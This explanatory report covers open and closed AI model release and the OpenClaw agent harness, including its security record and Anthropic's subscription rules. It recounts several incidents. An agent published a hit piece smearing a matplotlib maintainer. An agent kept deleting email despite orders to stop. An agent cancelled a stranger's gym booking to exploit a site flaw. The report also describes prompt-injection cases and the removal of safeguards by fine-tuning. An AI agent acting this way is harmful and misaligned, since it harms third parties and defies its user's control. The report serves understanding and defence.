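# Open and closed release of frontier AI models and agent tools

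## What is released when a model or an agent is released

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. Its abilities come from training, which produces a very long list of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is closed if the company that trained it keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access, and open-weight if the company puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. The strongest American models of 2026 are closed, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of theirs.

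Many people now use these models through agents, systems in which a model uses tools over many steps to finish a task. An agent has more parts than a model, and different people often own those parts, so there is rarely a single answer to whether an agent is open.

### The parts of an agent

A customer might email a small shop to ask whether Thursday's delivery can come on Friday instead. An agent that answers the shop's email needs weights, a harness, tools and hosting (computers to run on) to handle this request.

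The harness is ordinary software. It fetches the customer's message, adds the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model as text. The computer that hosts the weights processes it and returns more text, in this case a request to look up Friday in the delivery calendar. The model cannot open the calendar itself, so the harness looks up the date, adds the result and sends the whole text back. This loop repeats until the model returns a finished reply. The harness then applies the shop's rule for outgoing mail, perhaps by showing the owner a draft and waiting for approval. It may also store a note about the customer for next time. Resending the text is one reason agents use so many tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. Developers usually bill by the token.

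Each part can be open or closed independently of the others. The weights may be Anthropic's, which stay inside the company, or DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. The harness may be a mail company's product or a community project such as OpenClaw, whose code is public and which runs on other companies' models. The mailbox, one of the tools, may sit on a free mail server in the back office or with a provider that can block outside software. The parts can also run in different places, with the harness on the shop's laptop and the weights in a remote data centre.

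An agent can combine open and closed parts. If a shop answers customer email with an open harness on a closed model, the owner can read the exact rule that decides when a reply is sent without approval, but every customer's message still goes to the model's host, and the model's developer sets the price. If the shop uses a closed email product built on open weights, the product's maker gets the freedom that comes with the weights, but the shop does not.

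Running open weights on a machine in the shop would keep the mail private, but often the machine won't be big enough. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the analyst firm RedMonk, describes it as impractical to run locally. Most users of such a model rent hosting. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, while only 17% named model performance. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also found that open models reach production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and attributes the gap to tooling. In *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*, Hogg (2026) concluded from the first edition that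 the main competition is now over the harness.

Safety also depends on the combination. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman describes a framework that he and others published. He argues that nobody can judge a system's safety from the model alone, because the deployment environment and the safeguards around the model matter just as much. In the shop, a bad draft does little harm if the owner has to click to send it.

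### From internal use to full release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to a model, from no access for outsiders to unrestricted use of its weights, data and code by anyone. The table merges some of these levels and adds one for release to selected users. An API, in the third row, is a programming interface through which software sends requests to a model.

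| Form of release | Example | What the developer can still do | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Google's Flamingo | Everything | Nothing |
| Selected users | Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Choose the users, monitor them, update, price, withdraw | Use the model on the developer's terms |
| Public API | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Monitor requests, ban accounts, update for everyone at once, price, withdraw | Build the model into other software, and sometimes fine-tune it (train it further) on the developer's machines |
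| Downloadable weights | DeepSeek R1 | Set licence terms and publish newer versions | Run, fine-tune and keep a copy, and inspect the weights but not how they came about |
| Weights, data and code | Ai2's Olmo | The same as with downloadable weights | All of that, and also inspect the training data and repeat the training |

The big difference is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. If a fraudster uses a closed model to write scam emails, the developer can notice the pattern in the requests, close the account and add a new filter for every user the same evening. If the fraudster runs a downloaded copy, the developer cannot see the requests, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Bengio and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights, can take a model down, and that this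 stops many casual misusers. But a determined misuser can find a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

The same facts benefit an honest shopkeeper, because nobody can raise the price of a copy on the shop's own machine, change its behaviour overnight or take it away. Customers of closed models have no such protection. In 2026 a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cites this episode in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

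In practice developers combine these levels or move between them. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of Gemma, a smaller family that it distils from Gemini by training on Gemini's outputs. Companies also announce open models well before they release the weights. According to RedMonk, the delay is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred days or more for American ones, who do not always release the weights. In a staged release, a developer moves one model through several levels, opening it to progressively larger groups to find faults before everyone has access. A developer who starts with an API can publish the weights later, but cannot return to API-only access after that.

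In the best-known early case, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, citing worries about spam and offensive output. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full weights after nine months, staging the release by model size rather than by user group. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, and did not publish a language model's weights again until gpt-oss in August 2025. By then there was pressure from China. DeepSeek had released the weights of a strong model in December 2024, and 33 days later the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are now open in some way. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and open models held the next four.

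Debate over the right level of release is mostly about innovation, access and control. On innovation, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from Microsoft, argues that open-source software gave later engineers "a shared foundation of knowledge" and open weights can do the same. On access, Landay objects that when frontier models are offered through APIs, a few firms decide who may use them and at what price. On control, keeping the weights lets a developer stop misuse, and holding them protects a user from being cut off, but no form of release does both. How heavily misuse should count depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

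### What "open source" means for a model

In software the term has a fairly settled meaning, because the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains a definition and approves licences that meet it. In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. There the Open Source Initiative reserves the name for systems that anyone may use for any purpose without asking, study, modify and share. Permission alone does not get a person far, so the developer must also hand over the materials:

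- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including any code that filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item requires the developer to describe all of the data, including the parts it cannot share, and to explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it, but does not have to publish the data itself.

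Most releases that people call open include only the model's parameters. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe. The ten criteria printed with the comparison come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, so Mozilla mixes two standards, but the missing recipe is enough for all sixteen to fail the Initiative's AI definition. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models carry a licence that the Initiative has approved, but adds that this does not make them open source AI. Open-source licences also rest on copyright, and RedMonk notes that it isn't settled law that copyright covers weights.

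Some models do qualify. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example, and a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its model Apertus. Both are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. The European Open Source AI Index lists a version of Olmo with 32 billion parameters and a version of Apertus with 70 billion, and the latter is a fortieth of Kimi K3's count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones for the first time in 2025, while developers disclosed less about their data.

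People were still arguing about whether the definition was right when that crossover came in 2025. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* answers that researchers do not necessarily go back to the data when they modify a trained model. The Initiative also wants open source AI to exist in fields where the law forbids sharing the data, and Schneier grants that it has a point there. Others think the Initiative asks too much. In their view, people actually change a model using its weights and fine-tuning code, since training a similar one from scratch costs vastly more and hardly counts as modification.

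That last view is reasonable about modification but much weaker about study. Researchers working with Olmo added new information to the training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. The Open Source Initiative notes that they could do this only because they had the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Landay calls weights without any of this "open distribution". RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) goes further and rejects the term "open source" for AI altogether, while the European Open Source AI Index treats openness as a matter of degree and scores each component separately.

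### Why open code and open weights differ

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the shop's agent follows it and forwards the shop's invoices. If the harness is open, a contributor can find the code that allows forwarding without approval and add a check. Other contributors read and debate the few changed lines before accepting them, and everyone who updates gets the fix.

The model's tendency to follow planted instructions is spread over billions of numbers, called weights, which the European Open Source AI Index describes as "the most inscrutable component" of a model. A contributor can fine-tune the model on examples in which it ignores such instructions, but that changes many weights at once. Nobody can review the change by reading it, so reviewers have to test the new model, and the tests may miss cases that matter.

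For this reason the Open Source Initiative holds that open weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That slightly understates what fine-tuning can do, since it can adapt a model to a minority language or strip out its safeguards. But open weights are still not equivalent to open-source software, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. A programmer can change anything in open code, whereas the holder of weights has only the product of training. A participant in the Initiative's own forum, in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, illustrated the difference with the database program PostgreSQL. Anyone with its source code could rebuild it at once if every working copy vanished, but nobody without Meta's data and code could bring back Llama if every copy of its weights vanished.

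Even with the data and code, someone would have to pay for the training. Volunteers can write a harness in their spare time, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Some companies do give their weights away, and many people depend on a few of them. About 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads. The Open Source Initiative warns that when their developers share neither data nor code, the choices made in training become defaults for everyone who builds on the models.

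## OpenClaw: a community agent that runs on other companies' models

OpenClaw is a harness for a personal assistant. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and carries them out by reading email, running programs or browsing the web. Its code is open, but it contains no model, so each user has to connect one, often from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

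### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, a software developer in Vienna, started the project in November 2025. The first version did little more than send and answer WhatsApp messages. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, used the project's recorded history to list all its names. It was called Warelay on 24 November, Clawdis from 3 December and Clawdbot from early January 2026. Anthropic then complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to its trademark, Claude. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

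The confusion over names did the project no visible harm. On GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, people mark projects they like with a star. OpenClaw had about 114,000 stars around the time of the last renaming and 196,000 by mid-February. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 by 26 August and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure interest more than use, but by mid-February some 600 people had also contributed code.

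That month Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote on his website, steipete.me, that OpenClaw could become a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. He wanted to make an agent "even my mum can use", which would take access to the newest models and more thought about safety. OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open.

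Volunteers kept running it for some months. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* described tension over whether the project should stay an experiment for hackers or become a tool companies could rely on. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, started in July 2026 with corporate sponsors and a full-time staff of ten, including six engineers.

Version 2.0, released on 31 August, simplified installation and let several people work with one agent. OpenClaw says that 933 people contributed, 569 of them for the first time, and that the release includes more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all those the project had ever accepted. The project had previously put out 106 releases in 230 days, but this one took nearly seven weeks because the volume of work had become too large for the team's release process.

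### How a message becomes an action

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that stays running on the user's machine and holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and the other messaging channels. Suppose a user writes from a phone that their brother wants to know which iPad they bought for their father, and asks the agent to find out and answer him. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes what happens next in roughly these steps:

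1. The gateway receives the message and works out which agent and which conversation it belongs to.
2. OpenClaw loads the earlier conversation and some stored text files, and sends everything to the model.
3. The model and OpenClaw go through the usual loop of requests and results, in this case a search of the user's email.
4. OpenClaw saves what has changed, sends the brother his answer and reports to the user.

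The stored text files give the agent most of its character. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* lists seven of them, including one for facts about the user, one for long-term memory and one, named "soul", for the agent's personality. OpenClaw remembers things without changing the model's weights. If the user mentions a nut allergy, OpenClaw can write a line about it in a file and send that line to the model in later conversations. The user can therefore read the agent's memory, correct it, and keep it when switching to another model. The agent can also edit the files, including its soul file.

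A timer lets the agent start work without being asked, for example by sending a briefing every morning. The agent gains further abilities from skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for jobs such as querying a database. Users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub.

The user also chooses the model. The installer for version 2.0 looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and models already on the machine, though Anthropic restricts the use of its subscriptions in outside agents. The whole assistant can run on the user's own hardware if the model is local, but the developer of a closed model still receives whatever OpenClaw loads from the stored files.

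### Who decides and who pays

Anyone can propose a change to OpenClaw, and a group of maintainers, many of them volunteers with day jobs, decides which ones to accept. Because contributors use agents, the maintainers receive far more code than they can read. Some people opened hundreds of pull requests at once, and others copied strangers' pull requests to collect the badges that marked a trusted contributor. Steinberger now asks contributors for the transcript of their conversation with the agent, since it shows whether a person thought about the change. The maintainers also use AI to review AI-written contributions.

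Steinberger used to make every release alone and now makes them with a foundation employee. The foundation raises money, pays staff and holds the project to its open licence, but does not lead the technical work. According to OpenClaw's announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones."

The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. OpenAI also employs Steinberger, who leads a team there called Claw Labs, and gives the project access to its models and to Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws. Tencent pays full-time maintainers, and Nvidia has lent engineers. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

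None of this gives OpenAI ownership of OpenClaw. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and nobody can take back a version that is already out. If OpenAI left, the foundation would keep the code and its other donors, but it would lose free model use and perhaps the time of the person who makes the decisions. OpenAI is more likely to influence which features come first and work best. When a user picks an OpenAI model, for instance, OpenClaw now runs it by default through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. There may be good technical reasons for that, but it makes OpenAI's software part of the standard setup.

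OpenClaw is comparable to Chromium, the browser whose code Google publishes. Google adds closed parts to Chromium and distributes the result as Chrome. Microsoft and others build browsers from the same code, but Google pays most of the engineers, so rivals who dislike a change must maintain their own version at their own expense. OpenClaw's chief decision-maker likewise works for a company with a closed product in the same market, OpenAI. Unlike Chromium, OpenClaw belongs to a non-profit, whose largest donor is a university. The product that most resembles Chrome comes from Microsoft rather than OpenAI. Microsoft builds Scout, its agent for businesses, on OpenClaw and sends improvements back.

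Unlike a copy of Chromium, which is a working browser, a copy of OpenClaw still needs a model from somewhere else. The licence protects users from bad decisions by the foundation or its sponsors, but not from a model developer raising prices or closing accounts. Users can avoid those risks by running open-weight models themselves. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's open Nemotron models with one command, for people who have the hardware to run them.

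### The security record

An attacker can reach an agent like this over the network, through an add-on, or through something the agent reads. Attackers and researchers have found weaknesses on all three routes.

The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture*, but many owners made theirs reachable from the internet. Firecrawl, which sells a browser sandbox for agents and so has an interest in the subject, cites a scan by the security firm Bitsight that found 63% of more than 40,000 such installations open to remote attack. The scan covered only exposed installations, so the share among all users must be lower. Firecrawl also cites a January 2026 audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in the software, eight of them of the highest severity.

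According to Steinberger's own figures, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that senders had marked critical. Many of these described the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was built to do that. The figures support Steinberger's complaint about worthless reports, but they also mean that the project acknowledged about five flaws a day for almost four months, including ways around the sandbox and errors in the steps where a user approves an action.

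Skills are harder to police than the core code, because a malicious skill can use whatever access the agent has. According to the security blog jcmunera.pages.dev, a campaign called ClawHavoc badly affected the skill ecosystem while the maintainers were still securing the core. OpenClaw has since worked with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills. Automatic checks also make many mistakes. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

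The data OpenClaw stores is a further risk, because a break-in exposes all of it. Early versions could leave passwords and access keys in prompts, logs and transcripts. The maintainers have been replacing these with references to secrets stored elsewhere. Gavriel Cohen, who ran agents for a marketing agency, described other problems in The New Stack's *NanoClaw's answer to OpenClaw is minimal code, maximum isolation*. OpenClaw kept too much WhatsApp data, the operating system did not isolate one agent from another, and AI had written most of a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines. Cohen also noticed that it relied on an outdated package of his own. Customers of a closed agent could not have inspected its code this way. Cohen responded by writing NanoClaw, whose core has about 4,000 lines, few enough for one person to read.

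Hostile instructions hidden in an email or a web page are the hardest problem to fix, because OpenClaw's maintainers cannot retrain other companies' models. They can only limit the damage, for example by having a separate agent without dangerous tools read anything from strangers, or by requiring the user's approval before risky actions.

Requiring an agent to get approval works only if the harness enforces the requirement. In February 2026 the AI researcher Summer Yue told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. The inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limits, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to end it. A check in the harness's code would have survived the condensing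 because it would not have been part of the conversation.

OpenClaw can impose such checks but leaves much of this to the user. According to its documentation, sandboxing is off by default and the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they switched off the guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He has a point about the guardrails and the administrator rights, but ordinary users also have no sandbox by default.

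Steinberger defends the defaults by saying that OpenClaw serves one trusted person per agent, and that people who share an agent with strangers also share its powers. The maintainers told GitHub that users have also complained about tighter settings. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security argues that a fully safe OpenClaw would just be ChatGPT with extra steps.

Version 2.0 added controls on who can trigger an agent, what it can reach and where it may send credentials (Dotson, 2026, *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*). It also added shared sessions for teams, although OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person. The documentation still warns against using one gateway for people who do not trust each other. According to OpenClaw, an agent outside a sandbox can, in the standard setup, read the transcripts of other users on the same gateway.

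### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

These failures mainly harm the person who installed the agent. But in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent harmed someone who had never used it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his first account of what happened. The project was struggling with a flood of poor AI-written code and required a human who understood the change to vouch for every contribution. A user account named MJ Rathbun, which described itself as an AI agent, proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule.

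The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal details, which it mixed with invented ones in the post. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The agent linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. It later posted an apology, but left the attack online.

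Shambaugh investigated the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its anonymous operator came forward about a week later and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, then mostly left it alone. When the agent reported maintainers' comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand.

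The soul file that the operator released contains no instruction to harm anyone. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, and the agent may have added them itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The operator's story is impossible to check because the only independent record is the activity on GitHub.

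The attack persuaded some readers. By Shambaugh's informal count, about a quarter of the comments online sided with the agent, mostly where people had seen its post first. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The operator could have stopped it most easily. Holding every post for approval with a rule in the harness would have been enough, and so would reading the agent's reports with some care. After the post drew angry reactions, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and let it run for six more days. The operator had followed one standard piece of security advice by keeping the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, but this protected the operator's files, not Shambaugh.

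The companies behind the models were in a weaker position. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing, and a request for a blog post about a rejected contribution may not have looked alarming. Closed models also don't guarantee that an agent will behave well. In August 2026 Willison noted an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site and tested it by cancelling a stranger's place on the waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth to third. If an operator runs downloaded weights on their own computer, no company can refuse the request.

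OpenClaw's maintainers could have shipped different defaults. The standard soul file encourages the agent to have opinions and to rewrite the file as it learns, which is questionable for software that can publish on the web. But the maintainers could not see this particular agent or switch it off, and a determined operator can delete any safeguard from open code.

Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that no central actor could impose guardrails on someone who wants to misuse these tools. That is true of the software, but the agent also needed somewhere to publish. GitHub hosted its code, its comments and the blog where it published the attack, and could have suspended the account within hours of a complaint. Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff to keep the account as evidence and asked the operator to shut the agent down, after which the agent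 went quiet.

Holding the operator responsible afterwards would have been slow. Someone would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and might still have found nothing. A lawsuit might have failed anyway, as Shambaugh does not consider the post libellous. The Shamblog calls for rules that identify AI agents, tie each one to an owner who is liable for it, and require platforms to enforce this.

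### Agents that a company runs

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots do much the same work as OpenClaw, but the companies that sell them also run them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), in Fortune, describes Dots as agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

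OpenClaw has a good claim to have introduced some agent features first. Its users could already direct an agent from their phones and schedule jobs for it when Anthropic added both features to its own products in late February 2026. By then "claw" had become a general word for this kind of assistant. Anthropic's scheduled jobs ran only while the user's computer was awake with the app open. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argues that OpenClaw challenges the common assumption that a dependable agent needs one provider to control its model, memory, tools and security. The project's fast pace also caused problems. Two releases in April caused enough trouble that the team published a post titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", and jmerhi-mov.pages.dev, a blog that appears to be by one of the maintainers, describes Steinberger often working more than 18 hours at a stretch.

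It is hard to compare how many people use OpenClaw and Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The OpenClaw Foundation claimed in July that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week, but this figure does not show how many people use OpenClaw, because one person can create many claws and abandon them the same day. Muse and Dots are probably easier for most people to start with, since there is nothing to install or secure. Steinberger's own reason for joining OpenAI also suggests this.

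The companies' clearest advantage is accountability. If MJ Rathbun had been a Dot, OpenAI would have had an account, a payment method and a record of every instruction, and could have found out whether the operator ordered the attack. It could have stopped the agent without the operator's help, and an injured person would have known whom to sue. But OpenAI or Meta might not act quickly on a stranger's complaint, and the same records give each company a detailed view of its users' mail, purchases and plans. OpenClaw users who run their own model avoid this, and no company can shut down their assistant.

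Self-hosted agents could gain some of this accountability while remaining self-hosted. The OpenClaw Foundation has convened a council on agent identity, which might produce a standard way for an agent to show who is responsible for it. An operator with bad intentions would remove that feature from the code, so it would work only if sites such as GitHub turned away agents that lack it and could tell agents from people. MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an agent, which Shambaugh counts as luck.

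## Anthropic's limits on using Claude subscriptions in outside agents

An OpenClaw user who runs the agent on Claude can pay Anthropic for each token through the API or use a subscription. Subscriptions cost a flat $20, $100 or $200 a month, with usage limits for each five-hour session and each week. Anthropic designed them for its own products, such as the Claude app and its coding agent, Claude Code. They are much cheaper than the API for heavy users, so people also connected them to outside agents. In 2026 Anthropic first blocked this, then charged extra for it, then announced a compromise that it never put into effect.

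### From the January blocks to the current rules

The dispute began with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that used customers' Claude subscriptions by sending requests that looked as if they came from Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic began to detect and reject such requests. VentureBeat reported that the new filters also banned some users by mistake, and that Anthropic was reversing those bans. In February Anthropic put the rule in writing. According to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic officially bans using subscription authentication for third-party Claude use*, the company's documentation now prohibited subscription logins in any product but its own.

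Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside harnesses. The change took effect for OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with their Claude login but would pay separately for this "extra usage", according to the email they received, which the user firloop posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds for people who preferred to leave.

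After that the rules became hard to follow. Claude Code has a command, `claude -p`, that lets other software run it unattended. Cherny said publicly that this kind of use was allowed, so Steinberger spent time adapting OpenClaw to it. But Anthropic still blocked parts of the instructions OpenClaw sent with each request, as Steinberger complained on Hacker News later in April. Renaming a few things would have bypassed the filter, but Steinberger refused to do this.

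In May Anthropic announced a compromise that would take effect on 15 June. Each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents and other automated use, worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that automated use would consume this credit at API prices and that unused credit would expire each month. The change would benefit OpenClaw users who had been paying for extra usage since April, but people who ran Claude Code through `claude -p` would be worse off because that use had counted against their ordinary limits. Zed, a code editor that can run Claude Code, warned its heavy agent users of "a major cost increase".

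Anthropic paused the May plan on the day it was due to start. Under the current rule, set out in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), a signed-in subscriber's automated use through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK (Anthropic's toolkit for building agents) still counts against the ordinary limits. Since October, subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans have also been able to claim API credits worth $100 or $200 a month, while subscribers to the $20 plan get none. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the credits do not change subscription limits. The amounts are the same as in the May plan, but subscribers now get them in addition to the automated use their subscription covers.

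OpenClaw can therefore run on a Claude subscription again if it works through a logged-in copy of Claude Code on the same machine. Harnesses that use the login directly may still cost extra. Junaid (2026), in *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, tried this in July with Pi, another open harness, and got a warning that Anthropic would charge by the token. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or routing requests through their users' subscriptions. It also says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", which it does not quantify, and that Anthropic may enforce its restrictions without notice.

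### Why flat-rate plans and always-running agents conflict

A flat-rate plan, like a gym membership, is priced on the assumption that most subscribers won't use it most of the time. The limits are high enough for someone to work intensively for an afternoon, but Anthropic relies on that person not working around the clock. One commenter under firloop's post guessed that a subscriber might use about 15% of what the limits allow, and that an OpenClaw user might use six to eight times as much as a human. An agent could plausibly use that much. If OpenClaw's timer runs an agent every half hour, and each run sends the model 50,000 tokens of instructions, memory and past conversation, the agent will use 72 million input tokens a month even if nobody asks it to do anything.

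With some real work added, the month's total might be 100 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to Tunguz's *Jevons to Veblen*. Output cost exactly five times as much as input, as *No More Cheap Claude* notes, so input cost $5 per million. Through the API, the agent would have cost $500 for input and $125 for output, or $625 in total, about three times the price of the $200 plan.

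Caching can lower this bill a great deal. Most of the text an agent sends is the same as in its previous request, so Anthropic can store the processed text and reuse it for a fraction of the normal price. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* lists the prices for the newer Opus 5.5. Per million tokens, fresh input costs $4, output $20, storing text in the cache $5, and reading it back $0.20. The last column of the table assumes the agent stores 10 million of its input tokens and reads the other 90 million from the cache.

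| Monthly API bill | Opus 4.6, no caching | Opus 5.5, no caching | Opus 5.5, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million input tokens | $500 | $400 | $68 |
| 5 million output tokens | $125 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $625 | $500 | $168 |

With good caching, this agent would cost less through the API than the $200 plan does. But caching only works when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. If a harness puts the current time near the top of its instructions, the model has to process everything after it again. Text stored at the $5 price also lasts only five minutes, so an agent that wakes every half hour can't reuse it. Anthropic built its own harnesses to reuse as much text as possible. Cherny said that outside services were "really hard for us to do sustainably" because they bypassed this reuse.

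The subscription limits allow far more than this agent would use. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long agent tasks until it reached the weekly limits of several plans. According to TechSpot, it found that full use of a $200 Claude plan would cost roughly $8,000 at API prices, and full use of OpenAI's $200 plan as much as $14,000. These figures reflect what API customers pay rather than what the companies spend, so they don't show how much money the companies lose. In October, the firm's *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) estimated that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses to run models. That share of computing power includes everyone using Claude Code and the Claude app, and there is no separate figure for outside agents.

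These numbers help explain the anger over the May credit. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, said it would cut people's usage in outside tools by a factor of 25. For someone who used up a $200 plan every week, the cut would have been even larger, since $200 of credit would have replaced about $8,000 of tokens. For the agent in the example, without caching, the credit would have covered about a third of the bill.

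### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic gave different reasons for the limits in January and April. In January, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that disguised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. When a harness failed, users often blamed the model. In the April email, Anthropic cited capacity, saying that outside tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers of its core products.

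Shihipar's argument is a good one against tools posing as Claude Code. If OpenCode labels its requests as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's engineers may look for the fault in the wrong program. But the argument does not explain the April rule, because OpenClaw users could keep the same harness, with the same faults, if they paid for extra usage. That rule makes sense only as a matter of money and capacity.

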